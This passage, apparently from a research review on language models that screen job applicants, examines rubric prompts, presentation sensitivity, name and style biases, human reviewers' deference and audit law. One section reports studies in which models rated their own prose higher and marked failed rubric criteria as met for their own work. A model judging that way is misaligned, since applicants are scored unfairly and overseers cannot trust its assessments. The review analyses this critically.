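Scoring applications separately removes the effect of order, but the score may still depend on how an applicant presents the facts. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* measures this using rubrics written for 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of the skills and tasks that jobs involve. The study uses 102 invented candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified for each occupation.

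Each candidate's résumé came in five versions. The original used bullet points. Of the other four, one added redundant text, one turned the bullets into paragraphs, one polished the prose as an AI writing tool might, and one imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when extracting words from a document. An automatic check rejected five of the 510 résumés because the rewriting had altered the facts or revealed the candidate's level.

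Six small open models scored each résumé against the rubric. The researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job. Validity here is the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which changing the presentation changed the result.

| Screener | Stronger candidate scored higher | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
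| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Keyword matcher (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| Keyword matcher (TF-IDF) | 47.6% | 5.2% |

The keyword matchers were stable, but they ordered candidates only about as well as a coin toss. An office that tested only for consistency would have chosen one of them over Llama. The same two methods did no better with real candidates. Sood's *RecruitBench* used them to predict which of the candidates put forward by recruiters for 18 startup jobs would get an interview. When comparing a candidate who got an interview with one who didn't, one method ranked the one who was interviewed higher 51% of the time, and the other did so 48% of the time.

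The flip rates for the language models could overstate or understate the problem in real hiring. A change from a tie to a narrow preference counts as a flip, and a fifth of the original pairs were candidates at the same level, whose order could easily reverse. A flip can also correct a mistake. But both résumés in a pair changed in the same way, whereas real applicants use different layouts. One may gain from presentation while another loses, so the effect on a real ranking could be larger.

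Jumbled text had the largest effect on Qwen2.5-7B, another of the six models, changing 47.2% of its results. AI polish changed 40.4%, paragraphs 38.0% and redundant text 25.2%. This model barely outperformed the keyword matchers, so the order may not hold for better models. Jumbled text is the easiest of the four to prevent, since the office can ask for answers in a form instead of extracting them from uploaded documents.

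The format of the prompt also made a large difference. These models are designed for conversations with markers that show whose turn it is. When the researchers left the markers out but kept the same rubric and résumés, Llama-3.1-8B ordered only 62.2% of pairs correctly. Adding the markers greatly improved its accuracy but reduced its flip rate only from 35.7% to 29.6%. For Gemma, adding them doubled accuracy but raised the flip rate.

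All six models are small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger ones may well be more consistent. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* provides limited evidence of this. Each of its equal pairs consisted of two wordings of the same résumé, and GPT-5 declined to choose between them in 98% of cases for software jobs, so rewording rarely affected its choice. But rewording is a milder change than jumbling the text, and a model that treats two résumés as equal when comparing them could still score them differently if it read them separately.

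### Checking requirements one at a time

A model could instead identify which requirements a résumé meets and leave the rest to a fixed rule. Roy and colleagues compared this with other ways of asking. They created 15 résumés for each of 14 jobs from the Indian labor market, including software engineering, law and medicine. In each set, one résumé met exactly the stated requirements, and the others lacked up to three of them or had up to three preferred extras. For example, a résumé for a backend software engineer might omit SQL (a language for querying databases) or add Docker (a tool for packaging software).

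The four models judged each résumé 20 times at a temperature of zero. The study used six methods: a yes-or-no answer, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison of two résumés, a comparison of four, and what the researchers call a rubric, in which the model labeled each qualification as present, absent or unclear.

With the rubric, all four models reliably detected added qualifications. When three required qualifications were missing, however, the share they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Detecting additions is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because a model that labeled everything "present" would catch every addition and miss every removal. The models may have inferred the missing skills from the rest of the résumé, since someone who has spent three years building software, for example, has probably used SQL. Human reviewers in federal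 hiring are instructed not to make such inferences. If a model makes them anyway, a fixed scoring rule will include the unearned points in the applicant's total.

The 0–100 scores changed most when qualifications changed, and the yes-or-no answers changed least. In the software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three requirements were missing and rose to 81.2 with three extra qualifications, but it answered "shortlist" every time for all three versions.

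The same score meant different things for different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, so a score of 60 corresponds to "shortlist" with Nemotron and "reject" with DeepSeek. The match was nearly perfect for Nemotron, at 98.7%, but only about 80% for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, whose scores and verdicts therefore disagreed on about one résumé in five. An office that sets a cut-off with one model and then switches to another may change its hiring standard without meaning to.

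The scores also contained private weights, as some required qualifications affected the 0–100 score significantly more than others in 39 of the 56 combinations of job and model. A fixed rule for combining separate scores would remove these weights, as it would for human reviewers, but the low detection rates show that this works only if the separate labels are accurate.

Fifteen experts checked whether the résumés were in the intended order of strength and agreed 81% of the time on average. A few of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain a detection rate of 26%, because whether a résumé mentions a skill is less a matter of opinion than which candidate is stronger.

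### What example answers add

The study closest to the caseworker office's situation, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses* (Rubin and Grissom, 2026), used written answers instead of résumés. The answers came from teachers and other educators in Tennessee who hoped to become school principals. One question asked them to choose between two job candidates, a strict teacher whose students made exceptional progress and a popular one with a weaker record. Trained scorers and six language models rated the answers with the same rubric, which covered the strength of the reasoning, which candidate the person preferred, and six possible priorities, such as academic achievement or fit with the school.

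The models received the rubric in three versions. The shortest had only instructions, such as to rate how convincing the reasoning was from 1 to 5. The second added example answers for the score levels. A bare "I will choose Candidate x" was a 1, for instance, while a plan with several steps for assessing both candidates was a 5. The third also explained why each example deserved its score. Each model scored each of 141 written answers ten times per version, and the researchers compared its average with the human average. For the strength of the reasoning, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was:

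| Model | Instructions only | With examples | With examples and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Across all parts of the rubric, examples raised agreement by 0.07 on average, and examples with explanations raised it by 0.10. The weakest models gained most. The examples also made the models less lenient, which is roughly what anchors are supposed to do for human reviewers. The models' average score for reasoning was 3.42 with instructions only and 3.16 with the fullest version, compared with 2.88 for the human scorers.

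In Rubin and Grissom's results, the examples mainly moved the scores closer to the human ones and did little to make them more repeatable. The typical spread between runs fell from 10% of the scale to 8% for the written answers, and from 12% to 11% for a set of interview answers. The choice of model affected the spread more. Rubin and Grissom nevertheless write in their abstract that detailed prompts reduced variation in scores.

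Agreement was highest where the rubric asked for something concrete. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.92 or more with every version when scoring which candidate the person preferred, while human scorers agreed with one another at 0.86. Human scorers agreed at 0.79 on reasoning, and no model reached that level. These comparisons somewhat favor the models, because the model figures compare the average of ten runs with the average of several people, while the human figures compare individual scores, which are noisier. The study also didn't follow the participants into their careers, so it can't show whether a high score from a person or a model identifies a good principal.

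Some of the practical advice carries over to hiring. After 50 trial runs, the researchers chose to score each answer ten times. GPT-5's scores for reasoning had a typical spread of 0.37 points between runs, and averaging ten runs reduces that to about 0.12. The researchers also suggest that people recheck the answers whose scores vary most. Asking a model how confident it is was less useful, because about nine in ten of the confidence ratings were between 0.6 and 1.

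They also estimate that people need to score only 6% to 15% of the written answers to get a good idea of how well a model agrees with human scorers. This figure comes from averaging the results of 50 random samples of each size, so an office that scores a single sample of ten or twenty answers could get a result that is far off.

Other studies mostly support the use of examples. In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), removing three sample answers from a prompt for marking essays reduced agreement with human markers on one question from 0.66 to 0.50. In *AutoScreen-FW*, adding three sample résumés raised a small model's agreement with GPT-5.2 from 61% to 67%, but raised its agreement with GPT-5.1 by only about one percentage point. Both gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried many selections of résumés and reported the best.

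A more detailed rubric is not always better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to agree more closely with human markers when they were given examples, extra context and a separate call for each criterion, but less closely when the rubric was more complex. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), longer descriptions often helped when models gave a single overall score, but the pattern was different when they scored several traits. These results resemble Huffcutt's finding that interviews predicted performance best when scoring was moderately structured.

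The wording of a rubric's levels may matter more than their length. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a university research program that used a model to score applicants' statements. The program reports that scoring became more consistent, and much easier for staff to check, when each level described something a reader could observe instead of an impression. The program had to revise its rubric repeatedly after seeing how the model applied it, and it did not measure the effect of each change.

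### The missing comparison

None of this shows how much a rubric improves hiring decisions, because all three of Rubin and Grissom's prompts contained one. No published study appears to have compared one model's scores for the same job applicants with and without a full rubric. Roy and colleagues come closest, since their models judged the same résumés with and without a list of qualifications to check. But the models gave labels when they used the list and scores or verdicts when they didn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the criteria from the effect of the answer format.

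Sood had GPT-5.2 rank the same candidates with increasing amounts of information, though never with a rubric. With a plain prompt, the model ranked a candidate who got an interview above one who didn't 62% of the time. This rose to 66% when the prompt included a description of the hiring manager, based on a conversation about what the manager wanted, and to 68.5% when it also included similar candidates whom the company had accepted before. Knowing what the employer wants evidently helps, but the test measures how often the model matches the companies' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right. All the candidates had also already passed a recruiter's screening, which makes them harder to tell apart.

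*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes the kind of experiment that is missing from research on hiring. Three models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. Agreement among them was 0.77 when the prompt included the official marking rules and a model answer, 0.57 without the rules, and 0.47 without the model answer. Agreement among human examiners, who had both, was only 0.36. The marking rules made the models more consistent with one another, and the model answer, which is close to an anchor, had a larger effect.

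That kind of consistency may not make a model more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, clarifying a rubric made models agree more with one another but not with human raters. The human raters may have been wrong, but an office would need an outside check, such as an answer key, to find out.

These studies also omit the strongest commercial models of late 2026. The most capable models in the résumé-pair study date from 2025, and the presentation study used only small models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) covers fourteen models released up to April 2026, but it asked them for a yes or no without a rubric and measured only racial bias. Larger and newer models were generally better at spotting the stronger candidate, so the latest ones probably miss fewer qualifications than GPT-5 did. There is less reason to assume that they have stopped responding to order, because all four models that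 Roy and colleagues tested in 2026 still did.

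## Does a rubric make a language model treat applicants fairly?

A language model can follow a rubric and still score people differently for the way they express themselves. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* comes closest to testing this in hiring. It tested seven models on simulated interviews for software engineers, drawing on 100 questions. Each question had two answers meant to be equal in content, one confident ("My greatest strength is problem-solving") and one hedged ("I think one of my strengths is problem-solving"). The models scored answers from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and depth, using a rubric on which 3 means the answer meets requirements.

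Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, so only the average confident answer met the requirements. The paper reports the hedged average as 25.6% lower, but it is about 20% lower. All seven models scored confident answers higher, by about 0.4 points for a small DeepSeek model and 1.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B.

Some of that gap may be deserved, because the paired answers don't always have the same content. The confident candidate mentions task management tools when asked about balancing several projects, and the hedging candidate doesn't. The study had no condition without the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric reduced or increased the penalty.

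Three methods reduced the average gap, which was 0.67 points at the start. An instruction not to penalize hedging lowered it to 0.60. Adding examples of equivalent answers and asking the model to explain its reasoning lowered it to 0.52, though the gap grew for two of the seven models. Retraining worked best, but it was possible for only five models. Their average gap fell from 0.55 to 0.23, though one model's gap barely changed. The retraining rewarded models for giving both versions of an answer the same score. A model could do that by giving every answer a 3, so an employer would also have to check that the retrained model can still tell good answers from bad ones.

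### How a criterion lets style in

Hedging matters for group bias if some groups do it more than others. The paper cites a study of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. That is about one extra hedge every 560 words, so women would on average lose far less than 0.67 points. The penalty would fall mainly on people who hedge a lot, whatever their gender.

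A larger difference in writing style could do more harm. Suppose the benefits office adds "communicates clearly" to its caseworker rubric, and the model gives confident writers a 4 and hesitant writers a 2. If 60% of applicants from one group and 30% from another write hesitantly, the first group will average 0.6 points lower on that criterion, even if the model has no information about anyone's background.

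Whether the gap is group bias depends on the job. Clients need to understand what a caseworker tells them, so some kinds of unclear writing deserve a low score. But writing "I think" before naming the right rule doesn't make the answer wrong, and some hesitation is a good sign when two rules seem to conflict. The office's existing anchor for distressed clients avoids the problem fairly well because it is based on whether the applicant tells the client what will happen and when, which a reader can check regardless of tone.

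Style can also affect scores for other criteria. The researchers read Llama 3.3 70B's comments on 11 confident and 11 hedged interviews. The comments praised the clarity of eight confident candidates and credited five confident candidates with a clear understanding of the technical material. They did neither for any of the hedged candidates. This looks like the halo effect found in human reviewers.

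Models also scored job seekers in India lower than those in the UK and Ireland when rating real interviews. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash transcripts from 99 job seekers in India and 95 in the UK and Ireland, with names, cities and other identifying details replaced by placeholders. The prompt defined four criteria, including hireability and storytelling, and listed statements to rate from 1 to 5. Median scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the others. After adjusting for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and hedging, the researchers still found a gap of 0.44 points in hireability and 0.83 in storytelling. Hedging doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the amount of it made no significant difference.

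The two groups differed in experience, however. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older and may have had better stories about work. No human interviewers scored the same transcripts, so part of the gap could reflect better answers. The criteria also left plenty of room for impressions. One criterion was whether a recruiter would see the person as a "top-notch" candidate, which is much vaguer than an anchor describing what a good answer contains.

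### The same trait with different weights

A model can give two groups the same average score and still weigh their qualifications differently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested for this at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. They created 10,800 software developer profiles covering every combination of features such as skills, experience, daily rate and reputation. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash then used a ten-point scale to rate each profile's chance of being hired for 16 projects.

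Qualifications mattered far more than names. Too little experience cost a freelancer 2.25 points and having no record on the platform cost 1.2, while the average effects of a female or Arabic-sounding name were 0.002 and 0.001 points, neither of them significant. But the weights varied between groups:

| Profile | Effect of an Arabic-sounding name, compared with a European man's |
|---|---|
| Matches the project in every respect | −0.026 |
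| Same, but with too little experience | +0.045 |
| Same, but with no record on the platform | −0.094 |

Each of the last two figures adds the name's effect on a perfect profile to the change in the penalty for the weakness. The model penalized inexperience a little less in men with Arabic-sounding names, and a missing track record a little more. The average is near zero partly because the experiment contained every combination equally often. If most Arab freelancers on a real platform were newcomers with no record, their average would be lower than that of equally qualified European men.

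These effects are tiny. Scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so a difference of less than 0.1 would matter only to someone very close to a cut-off. Hoffmann and colleagues call the model's criteria for different groups "fundamentally different", which seems too strong a claim given such small differences in a single model. In a preliminary test, though, demographic traits counted for more when the model ranked profiles side by side.

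The pattern resembles the police chief experiment, where committing to criteria in advance removed people's preference for men. The equivalent for a model would be to score each criterion in a separate call, with the applicant's name removed, and then add up the scores using a fixed rule. Gemini gave a single overall score in this experiment, so the results don't show how well this method would work.

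### What an anonymous résumé still reveals

A résumé can reveal an applicant's background even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, which differed only in a final section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, one applicant might speak Mandarin and belong to a robotics club, while another speaks Malay and volunteers at a mosque. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details alone.

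Eighteen models compared each version with the original résumé, which lacked the final section. For the 50 jobs that neither men nor women dominate, the models chose the version with Chinese markers 64.8% of the time, versus 60.8% for white markers, 59.3% for Malay and 58.0% for Indian. Almost any added detail made a résumé more likely to be chosen. When the models scored résumés separately from 1 to 100, versions suggesting a Chinese man ranked highest on average and those suggesting a Malay woman ranked lowest.

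A robotics club might be relevant to an engineering job, so the researchers also ran a version in which only the listed languages differed. All four models in that test still preferred the Chinese version most often. The gap between the most and least preferred languages was 13 percentage points for GPT-5-mini but less than one point for Mistral Small. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, but a model may treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers in Singapore, where about three-quarters of residents are ethnically Chinese. If an employer agrees, Mandarin belongs in the rubric, where applicants can see it and object to it.

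The models had no rubric and gave only an overall verdict or score. Asking the models for a short explanation before the score slightly increased the average gap between groups, though the effect varied by model and could be due to chance. Telling four of the models that identical candidates should receive identical scores reduced the gap only from 6.7 to 6.1 percentage points.

A rubric that leaves out hobbies might help, but they are still in the model's input if it is given the whole résumé. It is safer not to collect them. The caseworker form has one question for each criterion, so it has no section for hobbies, although an applicant could still mention a mosque or a rugby team in an answer.

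### Models that prefer their own prose

Many applicants now write with the help of a language model, and the employer may be screening with the same one. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 résumés written by people before such tools became common, and had each of nine models write a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written summary of the same person and chose the one it judged stronger.

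GPT-4o picked its own summary over the human-written one almost every time. Some of its summaries may well have been better, so the researchers adjusted for length, vocabulary, tone and similar features. After this adjustment, GPT-4o's preference was equivalent to choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%, a gap of 82 percentage points. The gap was between 67 and 79 points for the other large models, and the smallest model had none. When GPT-4o only polished the applicant's own summary, its gap fell to 49 points.

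The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Five candidates each entered twice, once with a human summary and once with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten entries. Xu and colleagues report that applicants using the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantages in sales and accounting. Their chart plots the difference between two percentages, so these figures are probably percentage points, in which case the relative advantage would be larger.

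The results are less clear when both summaries come from models. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 70% of the time. In comparisons where human judges had rated the quality, none of the three models tested significantly favored its own summaries over another model's. So applicants may gain a lot from using any good model and only a little from guessing which one the employer uses. This advantage becomes group bias if some groups use these tools less than others with the same ability.

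Xu and colleagues tried two remedies on three models. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé reduced the gap by 17% to 62%. Letting two small models vote alongside the large one reduced it by 60% to 71%; for GPT-4o, it fell from 82 points to 30. But the small models had little or no preference for their own summaries, and replacing them with two coin flips would also have cut the gap by about half, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the combined vote chose better candidates.

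The models in these experiments judged overall presentation, which makes it easier for them to reward style. Scoring each criterion separately might reduce this problem, but evidence from outside hiring suggests it wouldn't eliminate it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models judge work against a rubric one criterion at a time, using criteria that a computer program could check. When the work failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if the work was their own. Using several models as judges reduced this preference but didn't eliminate it. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

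Another option is to rewrite all applications in the same style before scoring them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models favored their own answers less when different models' answers were put into a uniform style. But a hiring office would have to check that the rewriting didn't add or remove any qualifications.

### Do names help or hurt?

Audits of how language models respond to applicants' names have produced conflicting results. Tan and colleagues cite two audits from 2024, one by Nghiem and colleagues and one by Wilson and Caliskan, that found strong preferences for names associated with white people. Newer tests mostly find no gap or a gap in the opposite direction.

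*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gave fourteen models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the name, and asked whether to advance each applicant. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. That is close to the 1.6-point gap in the large field experiment with US companies that the study copied. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names.

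Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested only gender. Twenty-two models chose between two CVs for jobs in 70 occupations, and saw each pair again with the names swapped. They picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When the same models scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was negligible.

| Source | Models | Task | Effect of the name |
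|---|---|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | GPT-3.5 | Yes or no for one applicant | White names ahead by 2.1 points, men by 1.9 |
| *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* | 13 newer models (12 for gender) | Yes or no for one applicant | No gap, or Black names ahead by up to 3.0 points and women by up to 5.8 |
| Rozado | 22 models | Choice between two CVs | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | 22 models | Score for one CV | Negligible |
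| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Score for one freelancer | No average gap |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Scores for one interview on set criteria | No reliable gap by gender, caste or region |

The task given to the model explains part of the disagreement. If a model rates two equal candidates at 7.02 and 7.00, the difference disappears when the model has to give whole-number scores. When the model has to choose one of the two, the same difference can decide the choice every time. A model that is allowed to answer "neither" has less opportunity to act on such a small preference.

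Fairness also depends on the model. According to Rozado, the research that found a disadvantage for Black men used embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that résumés can be matched to jobs by similarity. Those results may not apply to a chatbot that receives instructions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests that companies' efforts to make chatbots less prejudiced first pushed them past neutrality and then closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini slightly favored Black names and the newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. But the study includes only one model from 2023, and models released a few months apart can differ. Llama 3.1 8B favored Black names by 3 points, while Llama 3.3 70B had no significant gap. An employer therefore can't tell from a model's age which group it favors, if any.

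Of these name tests, only the one with interview transcripts gave the model set criteria. It found no reliable effect, but the tests of single scores without a rubric found almost none either, so the criteria may not explain the result.

A small average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 15% of pairs (the flip rate), although only the applicants' names differed. About 2,180 of those decisions favored the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Most of them cancel out in the 3-point average, but each still meant that two people with the same application got different results. Gemma 4 31B's flip rate was only 2.3%. An office that wants the same application to get the same result should check the flip rate as well as the gap between groups.

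Hiding names is an inexpensive way to prevent these changes. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternated which label the men and women received, the models chose men and women equally often. They picked "Candidate A" slightly more often than "Candidate B", 52.3% of the time, so an office that compares applicants in pairs should assign the labels at random.

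## Do human review, audits and the law supply the missing checks?

An office can hide names and measure flip rates before it uses a language model, but in most places it doesn't have to. Many employers count on other protections to catch a screener's mistakes, such as human review of its recommendations, outside audits or the threat of a lawsuit.

### Do reviewers correct a biased model?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. A separate group of raters judged four of the candidates about equally qualified. Two of these four were white men, and the other two were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers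 discarded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants made their first choices without any recommendations. In later rounds they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, though the researchers had decided how often these favored white candidates. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose two white candidates and one from the other group:

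| Share of recommendations for white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations shown | 49% | 41% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were biased by about the same amount. When every recommendation went to one group, participants resisted slightly but still favored that group 85% to 91% of the time. They followed the bias whichever group it favored, so a reviewer would probably follow a newer model's preference for Black names as readily as an older model's preference for white ones.

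The experiment made it easy to agree with the model. The qualified candidates were equally good, so participants could follow its recommendation without choosing a worse one. The model also never recommended the unqualified candidate, which gave them a reason to trust it. A reviewer might well overrule a model that passed over an obviously better applicant. But applicants near a cut-off are often hard to tell apart, and that is where a small bias changes the most decisions.

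Skepticism about the model gave only limited protection. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to favor white candidates for high-status jobs when the model recommended only candidates from the other group. Hiring experience and familiarity with AI in hiring made no clear difference, though participants were recruited online and few were likely to be professional recruiters.

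To test a possible remedy, the researchers had half the participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés instead of afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations. Participants who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favor Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The difference was also an average over all the rounds, including those without recommendations, so it doesn't show that taking the test first made people less likely to follow a biased model.

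Human review may be fairer when recruiters have more time. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform to compare recruiters' own searches of a CV database with automatic matching and with a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automatic ones, and more deliberation made them fairer still. Bommasani and colleagues cite conflicting research on people who work with algorithms, including one study in which people made more discriminatory decisions with an algorithm than alone.

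An office could also have reviewers score each application against the rubric before they see the model's recommendation. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this. Reviewers could still change their minds, as nearly half the academics in the grant-review experiment revised scores they had already recorded. But the office could compare the scores from before and after to see how often reviewers shifted toward the model's recommendation, and whether they did so more often for one group of applicants.

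### Applicants whom no reviewer sees

Human review can't help applicants whose files never reach a reviewer. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites another in which half of employers said their tools automatically reject up to 50% of applications before anyone reads them. Both surveys come from companies that help people write résumés, so neither figure is very reliable.

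The volume of applications makes full review unlikely. Positions screened by pymetrics drew an average of 2,404 applications. At a minute each, roughly the pace in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, one reviewer would need a 40-hour week to read the applications for a single position. Having reviewers score a random sample of the rejected applications, without telling them the model's decision, takes much less time. If 10 of 100 rejected caseworker applications deserve 8 points or more, the office knows that the model is rejecting many people the office meant to interview.

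### A model's reasons and a reviewer's scores

Many language-model screeners give a written reason with each recommendation. These reasons are weaker evidence than the scores a human panel records under a fixed rule, though the two records look similar, because the scores determine the result. Suppose a caseworker applicant gets 3, 2 and 3, for a total of 8, which is just enough for an interview. If an appeals officer finds that the 2 should have been a 1, the total drops to 7 and the decision changes. If the officer finds a mistake in a model's written reasons, it isn't clear whether the decision should change, because the model might have made the same recommendation without the mistaken reason.

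If a model outputs its verdict before its reason, the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. A reason that comes first may influence the verdict, but it can omit other influences, such as a name or the page layout. A model's scores can also conflict with its verdicts, as they did on about one résumé in five for two of the models that Roy and colleagues tested.

Human reviewers can also raise a score to get the total they want, so the advantage comes from the fixed rule, not their honesty. An office that applies the same rule to a model's criterion scores can also test whether each score depends on what it is supposed to measure. If the record-keeping score stays at 4 after the office deletes everything the applicant wrote about keeping records, the score was based on something else.

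Written reasons may also make reviewers less likely to object. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, an AI system's answers had little effect on participants when it gave no reasons. When it gave reasons, participants conformed to its answers about as often as others conformed to a human majority. Those who read the AI's reasons seem to have changed their minds, whereas those facing a human majority often agreed aloud but gave a different answer on a private form. Hiring is a different kind of decision, but a fluent explanation could persuade a reviewer even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its result.

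### The impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools usually report the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the benefits office interviews 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another. The impact ratio is 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. To count as adverse impact, the gap must also be statistically significant. With 200 applicants in each group, the office interviews 60 from one and 40 from the other, and the gap is significant. With 50 in each group, it interviews 15 and 10, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A small employer can therefore have a large gap that no audit would flag.

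The impact ratio doesn't measure validity. An office that chose interviewees by lottery would have a ratio close to 1, even though a lottery can't identify who would make a good caseworker. A tool that predicted performance very well could have a ratio of 0.67 if one group had less relevant experience. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) adds that such measures describe whole groups and cannot explain any single decision, so a rejected applicant can't use one to find out why they were rejected.

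### Passing on average

Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics is the research behind news reports in June 2026 that hiring tools can pass an audit and still be unfair. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, to imagine a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance. Here is that pattern with invented numbers and 100 applicants from each group for each job:

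| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Finance | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

An auditor who combined the two jobs would find perfect equality, although the tool fails the four-fifths test in both.

Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If the models had recommended these applications at the rate of the most-selected group, about 11,500 more from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

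With hundreds of positions to test, some would look discriminatory by chance. Correcting for this lowers the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%. Adverse impact affected 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 did, so they think they underestimated the total.

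Pymetrics says it tries to remove adverse impact from each model before an employer uses it. Outside researchers paid by the company inspected seven models and found that all had been trained with a constraint meant to do this. The gaps among real applicants suggest that testing before launch is not enough, perhaps because the people who apply for a given job differ from those in the test data.

Auditing the stages of a hiring process together can also hide gaps. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audited the system of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant difference. At the shortlisting stage, however, the impact ratio between men and women was 0.79 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Differences in experience or in the jobs people wanted could explain some of these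 gaps, but an auditor who looked only at the final hires would have missed them.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and notify candidates in advance. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation.

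Few employers appear to have published audits. *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that only 5%, or about 20, had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96% reported impact ratios above 0.80, but this is not very reassuring because employers with bad results have an obvious reason not to post them. The other 95% of employers may not have been breaking the law, since employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tool. As a result, outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the rules.

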